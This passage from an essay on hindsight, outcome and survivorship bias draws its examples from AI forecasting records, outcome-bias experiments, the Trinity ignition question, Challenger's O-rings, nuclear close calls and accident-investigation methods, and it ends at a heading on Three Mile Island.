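Historians complained about this problem long before psychologists measured it. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised writers who studied the past with reference to the present. These writers sorted people into friends and enemies of progress, and presented modern liberty as the goal the friends had worked towards. The name comes from the Whigs, an English political party whose supporters told the nation's history as a steady advance towards parliamentary government. Butterfield argued that religious liberty grew out of a conflict between Catholics and Protestants, most of whom did not want it.

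Linear histories of invention are a form of Whig history, which presents the past as progress towards the present. In the usual account of the bicycle, the penny-farthing with its huge front wheel was an awkward step towards the modern "safety" bicycle, which has two equal wheels and a chain. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged this account in 1984, noting that athletic young men liked the penny-farthing because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. Harry Lawson's chain-driven bicycle of 1879 looks like the obvious ancestor of the modern one, but it sold badly. Inventors tried many other designs in those years, most of which the linear account omits.

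Survivorship bias also operates inside a single case. Someone who traces the modern bicycle back through its ancestors will see only designs that led to later ones, because the designs that led nowhere are not ancestors. The historian R. H. Tawney, whom Fischhoff quotes, described other historians as "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

Linear stories make *technological determinism* look more convincing. In its strong form, this is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it. Many historians of technology reject that view. Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) distinguishes it from a softer version, in which technology has powerful effects but people also shape it.

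The critics can overreach as well. Showing that bicycles could have had different wheels doesn't show that the world could have gone without cheap personal transport. Scholars who look for controversies in technology will also find many, much as someone who looks for cases of restraint will find those. Whether an invention would have appeared anyway has to be judged case by case.

### What forecasters expected from AI

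For recent technologies, forecasts recorded before the results came in provide a partial check on hindsight bias. AI has an unusually good record of such forecasts.

| Advance | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats a top professional at Go without a handicap | Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program, guessed "maybe ten years" in 2014 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 |
| Best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems | 12.7%, from forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in August 2021 | 50.3% |
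| The best MATH score that AI had reached by mid-2025 | Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance of it in 2022, experts 21.4% | AI reached it |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters gave 2.3%, experts 8.6% | AI reached it in July 2025 |

The last two rows come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which compared the forecasts with events in 2025. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the 2021 paper that introduced MATH, also gave a pessimistic forecast. It said that if trends continued, simply building larger models would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning.

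Later accounts make the progress sound much smoother. In 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale". The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that a small group of people had predicted the advances correctly by trusting the trend lines.

They are partly right. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published formulas showing how a model's errors in predicting text fall as it gets larger and trains on more data. But the formulas don't give the error rate at which a model will be able to solve olympiad problems. Scale also wasn't the only cause of the 50.3%, which came from a very large model that had additional training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning and gave its most common answer over many attempts. Attributing the result to scale alone leaves out these other methods, which might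 not have worked.

Altman or Aschenbrenner could reply that these panels were mostly outsiders, and that people inside the companies knew better. That may be so, and private expectations leave less of a record. But two well-known writers on AI risk who followed the field closely didn't think an olympiad gold by 2025 was obvious when they publicly compared their odds in early 2022. Paul Christiano gave it 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, gave it at least 16%.

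The gold medal should still change our estimates of AI progress. Suppose someone in 2022 considered two views equally likely, one that put the chance of a gold at 2.3% and one that put it at 50%. After the medal, they should consider the faster view about 96% likely. The low forecasts are now good evidence that those forecasters underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but they are a poor reason to claim that everyone should have known this at the time. The rows in the table also aren't independent tests, since three of the four concern mathematics and those three results relied on the same methods.

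Some confident forecasts were too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. A history that includes only the advances that happened makes people who trusted the trend look like better forecasters than they were.

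People can also select forecasts with hindsight. They repeat Coulom's guess because it was so far off, and they don't quote the Go programmers who said nothing memorable. The Forecasting Research Institute's record is more useful because the institute fixed its questions in 2022, before anyone knew which forecasts would be badly wrong. On one question, experts gave a 43.5% chance to the score that AI reached by 2025 on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, so that result was hardly surprising.

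## Lucky outcomes and near misses read as proof of safety

Outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias, since people who know the exact odds of a gamble still tend to think better of the gambler who won. It affects how people judge precedents in which somebody took a serious risk with a new technology and nothing went wrong.

### Rating a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead with the operation. At separate points in the list, the students read two versions of this case that differ only in whether the operation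 succeeds or the man dies.

Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Yet they knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the patient's death was not evidence about the quality of the decision. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards agreed that they shouldn't take the outcome into account, and the eighth was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

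Later experiments used a scale from −30 to 30 and included simple bets decided by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could have known more than the odds.

| Decision | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 18.6 | 12.9 |
| Man takes an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Man takes the certain $200 | 15.1 (the bet would have lost) | 9.3 (the bet would have won) |

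The last row shows that people also judge a cautious choice by what would have happened otherwise. An official who cancels a risky project may look wise if another country's version explodes, and timid if that version works.

Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They found some support for this in ratings of physicians and of winning or losing bets, but not in several other comparisons, so it explains only part of the bias. Some students seemed to treat luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

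In the last experiment, 111 students considered letting a classmate draw cards on their behalf, with $20 for each red card. One deck was half red, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mix of colours. In two of the four versions, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched. If every mix is equally likely, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance that the next one is red to about two thirds, and drawing a black card lowers it to about one third. So the classmate should have switched only after losing. But 13 of the 29 students who read about the winner became more willing to let the classmate decide, compared with three of the 29 who read about the loser.

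Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The effect was large, with a $d$ of 1.10 when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. The researchers tested only one scenario, and no group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises the rating or death lowers it.

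Unlike the students in 1988, most of these people thought they should take the outcome into account. The 44 who disagreed still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

### Whether the first nuclear test could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. The Manhattan Project detonated its first bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. The atmosphere didn't catch fire, but that alone doesn't show that the decision to test was sound.

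It is hard to establish what the physicists knew at the time. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, worried about ignition at one point, and that several colleagues gave persuasive reasons why it couldn't happen. Teller and Emil Konopinski apparently wrote a report in 1943, but Wellerstein has seen only references to it. The report people usually quote, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, 13 months after the test.

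The three physicists compared the energy gained with the energy lost. Fusion heats the air, but hot electrons radiate energy away, and most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. The losses still exceeded the gains, by a factor of about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the energy from fissioning more than a million kilograms of bomb material, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned one or two kilograms.

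They were less certain at the end of the report, mentioning the "distant possibility" of some less simple kind of burning and calling for further work. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein points out that Teller was trying to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty. Hans Bethe, by contrast, said in 1991 that physicists had known before the test that ignition was impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Both men were speaking after the bomb had worked. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

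In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory concluded that no bomb could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains.

There was never any danger, but that doesn't justify the decision to go ahead with Trinity. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody was in no danger that day, but was still reckless unless they had some reason to believe the road was empty. Whether the Trinity decision was justified depends on how good the physicists' reasons were in July 1945.

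When a calculation gives a tiny risk, most of the remaining danger may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in 2010 about particle accelerators. It also applies to the Manhattan Project physicists who calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Suppose they had a 1% chance of having made a serious error, and ignition had a 1 in 1,000 chance if they had. The total risk would be 1 in 100,000. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that is 23,000 expected deaths. Weapons designers did make serious errors. In 1954 American designers expected about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

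The decision to go ahead with the Trinity test was probably sound with respect to atmospheric ignition, because only an enormous error in the calculation would have mattered. The test's success adds almost nothing to the evidence from that calculation. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the test would have ended the same way 99.999% of the time. Anyone who cites Trinity as a precedent for handling an extreme risk well or badly needs evidence of what the physicists had worked out before the test, so the 1943 report would be more useful than the 1946 one.

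### When an outcome is evidence

Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when we don't know what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept this and add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead the people judging them. If all we know about a space shuttle is that it exploded, we can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision.

However, successes are much weaker evidence than disasters. Suppose half of all managers are careful, with a 2% chance of disaster on each project, and half are careless, with a 10% chance. After a disaster, the chance that the manager was careless is

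$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.02}=83\%.$$

If half of managers are careless, and careless managers succeed 90% of the time while careful ones succeed 98% of the time, the chance that a manager is careless after one success is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98), or 48%, barely below the initial 50%. An employer who dismissed managers after disasters would often be right, but one who promoted them after a single success would be choosing almost at random. Baron and Hershey note that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well, so careless decisions that ended well are likely to stay hidden, and later writers may count them as good judgment.

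### Escaping by luck

A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by chance. Unlike an ordinary success, it contains a warning, so one might expect people to learn from it.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the one whose mission had failed. In further experiments, everyone saw the same data on failures, but people who also read about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risky option. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

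*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same effect with hurricanes. People who read that a house had escaped damage by luck in earlier storms were less likely to buy flood insurance or evacuate.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can also make people more cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Their settings were a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in the path of one, and an oil rig in a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. For instance, a homeowner whose house survives a hurricane may conclude that it is strong, but seeing a fallen tree a metre from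 the bedroom might lead the same person to buy insurance.

How people interpret a near miss probably depends on their personality as well as on the wording. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of strength or weakness. The scores predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario.

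Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the failure data, so the additional stories shouldn't have mattered. But real homeowners rarely know how strong their roof is, so a roof that has survived three hurricanes deserves more trust than an untested one. The mistake is to treat survival as evidence of strength without considering how much of it was luck.

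### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint kept hot gas from escaping. The designers expected no damage to the rings, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them. They found in tests that a ring could still seal with more erosion than that, and judged the joint safe to fly.

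*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces what followed. Erosion returned on later flights. Each time, engineers analysed it, accepted a little more damage as normal, and recommended flying again. In 1985 gas got past the first ring in one joint and eroded the second, a backup. Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people in an organisation accept a departure from what they originally expected so many times that it stops looking like a departure. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules and that each step looked reasonable to the people who took it, contrary to the popular story that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

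Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to engineers treating the uneroded part of an O-ring as a safety margin. The rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

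On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching *Challenger* below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had left the worst soot behind the O-rings. NASA managers replied that a launch at 75°F (24°C) had also caused damage. Both sides were looking mainly at flights with damage, which had happened in both cold and warm weather. When the commission that investigated the disaster later included the flights without damage, the link between cold and damage became clear.

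| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings in these joints |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F (18°C) | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. The engineers were right about the cold, but by leaving out the undamaged flights, they selected on the dependent variable and hid their best evidence. The 65°F dividing line is also easier to choose after the accident. The company's managers overruled the engineers, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

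NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before the Challenger accident. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only a risk above about 12% per flight. Feynman reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. With the engineers' figure, 24 successes in a row would still happen 79% of the time, so the record was too short to show which estimate was right.

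The same thing happened with *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after foam damaged its wing during launch. According to Engineers Ireland, debris strikes worried engineers at first but became acceptable as shuttles kept returning safely.

Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That may well be true, but investigators found those near misses by working backwards from disasters. Engineers must accept some unexpected wear on nearly every complex machine, and authors rarely write about the cases in which accepting it was the right decision.

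### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People sometimes treat this record as proof that humanity can live safely with a very dangerous technology. If war breaks out at a constant rate $r$ per year, the chance of 81 years without one is $e^{-81r}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$r=\frac{3.0}{81}\approx 3.7\%.$$

The record therefore rules out, at the 95% level, only a risk above about 3.7% a year. Lower risks could still be intolerable.

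| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%. The risk may be close to 0.1%, but the record is weak evidence for that figure over 1%. The calculation treats every year alike, although 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was surely more dangerous than most.

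Close calls might provide more information, since there have been several of them and no wars. These are six of the best known:

| Date | What happened | Reason to doubt that war was close |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, calmed him down | Veterans disagree about what the captain ordered |
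| November 1979 | Training data on American warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack | Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing |
| June 1980 | A faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming missiles | The numbers kept changing and didn't match the sensors |
| September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm | Russian officials say that a launch would have required confirmation from other systems |
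| November 1983 | Some Soviet officials may have feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for an attack | The historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders did not expect war |
| January 1995 | Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on | Relations with the United States were fairly good, and the rocket soon turned out to be harmless |

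If each of six crises had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, all six would end well 53% of the time, because $0.9^6=0.53$. With a 1% chance each, all six would end well 94% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, six good endings rule out only a chance above 39% per crisis. The fact that these crises all ended peacefully therefore shows very little about how dangerous they were.

People who disagree about nuclear close calls know roughly the same facts. A 2014 study for the British think tank Chatham House examined 13 cases and concluded that luck and individual judgment had played an uncomfortably large part. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais, writing in 2017, reviewed 37 episodes and credited human prudence and effective safeguards. Tinsley and colleagues found the same two interpretations in their experiments, where people saw a near miss either as a disaster that almost happened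 or as one that didn't happen. A longer list of episodes strengthens Tertrais's argument only if they were similarly dangerous. If all 37 had been equally dangerous, their good endings would rule out a chance of disaster above about 8% each. But many of them were probably minor, and their good endings don't show that the few serious ones were safe.

Nobody has a full list of close calls. American records are much more open than Russian, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani ones, so the true number is probably higher than the known one. But participants and journalists have reasons to make an incident sound more dramatic than it was.

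Whether another close call should raise or lower our estimate of the risk depends on what we already know. The annual risk is the number of alarms per year multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to war. A new alarm that ends peacefully shows that alarms are more common than we thought, and also that they are easier to survive. Suppose our knowledge of how often alarms occur is worth as much as having seen $a$ of them, and our knowledge of how they end is worth as much as having watched $n$ of them. Compared with a year without an alarm, the new one multiplies the estimated risk by

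$$\frac{1+1/a}{1+1/n}.$$

Someone who thought alarms were almost unheard of ($a=1$) but had a fairly firm view of how they end ($n=10$) should raise their estimate by about 80%. Someone who knew of many alarms ($a=20$) but had little idea how they end ($n=2$) should lower it by 30%. Either reaction to a close call can therefore be rational, but neither person should treat the peaceful ending as proof of safety.

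### Precursor analysis

Nuclear regulators had the same problem, since they wanted to know the risk of a meltdown before many had happened. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, someone noticed the valve after about 20 minutes, and the fuel survived. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a reactor by the same manufacturer, and its operators made much the same mistake. That reactor had been running at 97% power, and about half the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had written a warning after the first event, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

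The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. For each serious malfunction, analysts calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity and one of its two backup generators won't start. If the other generator has a 5% chance of failing, and the operators then have a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time, the chance of core damage is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

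Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the meltdown rate. Suppose a country has 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. That alone rules out only a rate above 0.3% a year. If the country also recorded 20 precursors with a 0.1% chance of meltdown each and one with a 5% chance, the expected number of meltdowns is 0.07, or about 1 for every 14,000 reactor-years. This estimate can be too high, because a single chain of failures may produce several precursors.

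The programme's first study, published in 1982, found 169 precursors in American records from 1969 to 1979. It estimated the rate of severe core damage at between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, far above the 1 in 20,000 for core melt in a 1975 official study. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, when a rate of 1 in 600 would have led us to expect about seven. Either the estimate was too high, or the plants became much safer after Three Mile Island, or both. Precursor analysis can correct complacency, but it can also exaggerate the danger if analysts underestimate the safeguards that held.

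This method is much harder to apply to nuclear war. Engineers know how often backup generators fail because they have tested them thousands of times, but nobody can repeat the night of September 1983 to measure how often it would have led to war. The 10% in the earlier calculation is therefore a guess. If each of the six close calls in 81 years had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, the risk is 0.74% a year, or 52% over a century. If each had a 1% chance, the risk is 7% over a century.

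### Catastrophes that leave no observers

If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be writing about it, so every later writer was bound to find that the world had survived. A reader commenting on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog argued that the Earth's continued existence is therefore "less powerful evidence than one would think".

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that observers can't find, in their own past, any catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. The record of huge asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions may therefore make such events look rarer than they are, especially the most destructive and most recent ones. The paper calls the hidden part of the record the *anthropic shadow*.

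Suppose a catastrophe had a probability $P$ of happening during some past period, and observers would still have appeared afterwards with probability $Q$. Among worlds that have observers, the odds that the catastrophe happened are

$$\frac{P}{1-P}\times Q.$$

The same odds formula applies here, with survival in place of citation. If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 10%, the odds are 1 to 10, so only 9% of the worlds with observers have the catastrophe in their past. An observer who took 9% as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

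Several writers have since argued that the inference fails, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, who rejects the analogy with survivorship bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). For example, a bomber pilot who has come home from 20 missions could not have found himself dead, so in one sense he was bound to observe that he survived. His survival is still excellent evidence that a mission doesn't have a 50% chance of killing him, because the chance of surviving 20 missions that dangerous is about one in a million.

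The same reasoning applies to a hazard that might have killed everyone. Suppose we think the hazard was equally likely to have been harmless or to have had a 50% chance of ending humanity by now. Our survival is twice as likely if the hazard was harmless, so if we count it as evidence, we should raise the probability of harmlessness to 67%. If we take our survival as given, we should stay at 50%. Defenders of the anthropic shadow have to explain why we should ignore our own survival when the pilot shouldn't ignore his.

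The pilot's case is clearer because he existed before the first mission and could have written down his chances. Similarly, people in 1945 could have predicted how likely they were to survive the threat of nuclear war until 2026. But nobody existed to make a prediction before a giant asteroid struck the early Earth, and philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence in such cases. Max Tegmark and Bostrom suggested a way around this in 2005. If something often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such disasters happen to a planet less than about once in a billion years.

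Even if the anthropic shadow argument is right, it makes little difference for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. If one nuclear war in five would kill everyone, the 81-year record would still limit the risk of a war with survivors to 3.7% a year. The limit on the total risk would then rise from 3.7% to about 4.6% a year.

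## Hindsight in accident investigation

People who cite an accident as a precedent usually rely on an official report, or on a book or article based on one, rather than on the raw evidence. The investigators who wrote the report knew the outcome before they started. If that knowledge distorted their judgment, the lesson others take from the accident will be distorted too.

### Judging the same conduct after different outcomes

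In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested whether experts judging their own field would do better than Fischhoff's students, who knew little about Nepal. The experts were 112 practising anaesthesiologists. The researchers took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent.

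The anaesthesiologists then judged whether the care had been appropriate. When the researchers changed the injury in a case description from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed it from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. Every version described some harm, so only the severity of the harm accounted for the difference.

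Ratings like these can also create a false pattern. If reviewers find more bad care whenever a patient dies, hospital records will make deaths seem to follow bad care more often than they do, and someone who studies the records later will mistake this for a real finding about medicine.

Outcomes don't always have so large an effect. In a survey of community physicians based on malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome hardly affected whether respondents thought the doctor should have called in a specialist, but changing the patient's symptoms affected this a great deal. Perhaps the outcome influences people less when they judge one specific action than when they grade someone's care overall.

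Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris might jam under the bridge and flood the neighbourhood unless the city paid an operator to raise it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

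Some students heard this presented as a planning meeting and had to decide whether to hire the operator. The others heard nearly the same testimony presented as a trial. In that version, a barge had jammed under the bridge, and a flooded bakery was suing the city for not hiring an operator.

| Group | Said the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Planning meeting, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
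| Trial, after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The evidence favoured the city. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, or 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge, so a flood would also have required something to jam. The judge told the students at the trial to use only what the city could have known when it decided, so they couldn't justify a higher figure by saying they had learned from the flood.

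Part of the gap may come from the setting, since a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction on the burden of proof, and their students decided alone rather than deliberating as real jurors do. But if trials make people harsher in general, that is still a problem for anyone who draws lessons about an accident from a court's judgment.

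The judge reminded students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone, but the warning had no effect. Students didn't have to write any alternatives down, as the successful methods required. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more hopeful about instructing jurors. Some legal scholars would go further and have the jury decide on negligence before it hears about the harm, although jurors would probably guess from the trial itself that something had gone wrong.

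### First and second stories

Safety researchers have tried to change how investigators work. About 20 of them met health-care leaders in Chicago in December 1997, and Cook, Woods and Miller (1998) wrote up the discussion in *A Tale of Two Stories*. They call the usual account of an accident the *first story*. In it, investigators find the person closest to the harm who could have acted differently, blame "human error" and stop. The *second story* explains why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

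In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe a first story from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant because the assistant's observations didn't match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and traced the imprecision to systematic factors.

Accident findings can stand for years even when they are wrong. In 1994 a British military helicopter crashed into a Scottish hillside, killing all 29 people aboard, and the official inquiry found the two dead pilots guilty of gross negligence. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) cites a complaint that the inquiry had not seriously examined reports of helicopters moving without a command from the pilot. The government withdrew the finding in 2011 after an independent review. Until then, the official finding supported citing the crash as a case of reckless flying.

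Cook and Woods describe a case that shows how a second story comes about. During a heart operation, anaesthesiologists set up a pump to drip a drug that lowers blood pressure. They had assembled it in a way that let the drug run freely, but a closed valve further along the tube hid the mistake. When they opened the valve, the drug poured in and the patient's blood pressure fell. The pump's display showed no flow, and the foil that protected the drug from light kept them from seeing the bag empty. They pressed the off button, which cut the power but not the flow, and treated the falling pressure with other drugs. They worked out what had happened only when they found the bag empty.

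Everyone blamed the first incident on operator error until a week later, when a senior anaesthesiologist was using a similar pump and it delivered a drug while appearing to be off. Researchers took the pump away without altering it and varied the settings on a second one until it behaved the same way. They also saw staff assemble the pump incorrectly during routine work without causing harm. The manufacturer had correctly reported to the regulator that the device worked as designed, but the design made a dangerous state look safe.

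### Rebuilding the view from inside

Dekker describes three habits that lead investigators back towards the first story. His main example is an American Airlines jet that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995.

Investigators sometimes group scattered remarks into a theme. In one crash, they concluded that the crew had been in a hurry, based on remarks made over more than half an hour of flight. The pilots had a separate reason for each remark, and together the remarks suggest hurry mainly to someone who knows that the plane hit a mountain.

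Investigators list what people could have done to avoid the accident. Such a list may help prevent the next one, but it doesn't explain why people acted as they did. It also presents a messy sequence of events as a series of choices that the crew got wrong.

Investigators compare behaviour with rules and data they have found afterwards. The aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the Cali crew they were turning the wrong way. Dekker replies that data can be *available*, or physically present in the cockpit, without being *observable* to pilots who are busy with something else. Practice rarely matches written procedures exactly, even on flights that land safely, so finding a mismatch after a crash explains little.

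Combining his method with that of Cook and Woods gives roughly these steps:

1. **Keep going after "human error".** The phrase marks something that still needs an explanation.
2. **Write down what happened, in order and with times.** Use the language of the people doing the work. "The pilot selected the wrong beacon at 21:37" is a record that others can check, whereas "the pilot lost situational awareness" is already a theory.
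3. **Rebuild what people could see at each moment.** Set the readings and alarms beside their words and actions, and separate what was on display from what they are likely to have noticed.
4. **Find the goals that conflicted.** An anaesthesiologist wants more time to examine a patient, and the surgical schedule leaves less. Many of these pressures appear in no written rule, but an earlier reprimand for a delay may reveal them.
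5. **Ask why the same actions usually worked.** People mostly do what has succeeded before, so an investigator has to find out what was different this time.
6. **Only then move to general concepts.** Link each one to specific evidence, so that others can compare the accident with accidents in other fields.

Step 5 is the easiest to forget because people don't investigate normal days. It also supplies the cases that did not end in disaster, which the engineers debating the *Challenger*'s O-rings left out.

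### Leveson's CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) and describes it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The method treats safety as a problem of control. Each level is supposed to constrain the one below it, from regulator to company to managers to operators to machine, and information is supposed to flow back up. An accident means that some of this control failed.

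The analyst first names the hazard and the safety rule that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure and works through it. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to record for each part: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the conditions that led to those actions, and the flaws in its model of the process it was controlling. Their examples include a Comair pilot's analysis of the airline's 2006 crash in Kentucky, in which the pilots took off from the wrong runway, which was too short.

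The two approaches overlap considerably, since both ask why an unsafe action looked reasonable and both warn against blame. But a second-story investigation usually starts with the people nearest the accident and works outwards as far as the evidence and the investigator's patience allow. A CAST analyst has to ask the same questions about the regulator as about the pilot, which makes it harder to stop early. However, CAST's diagram of responsibilities shows less about what a tired crew noticed at a particular minute, so an investigator could sensibly use both approaches.

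### Three Mile Island

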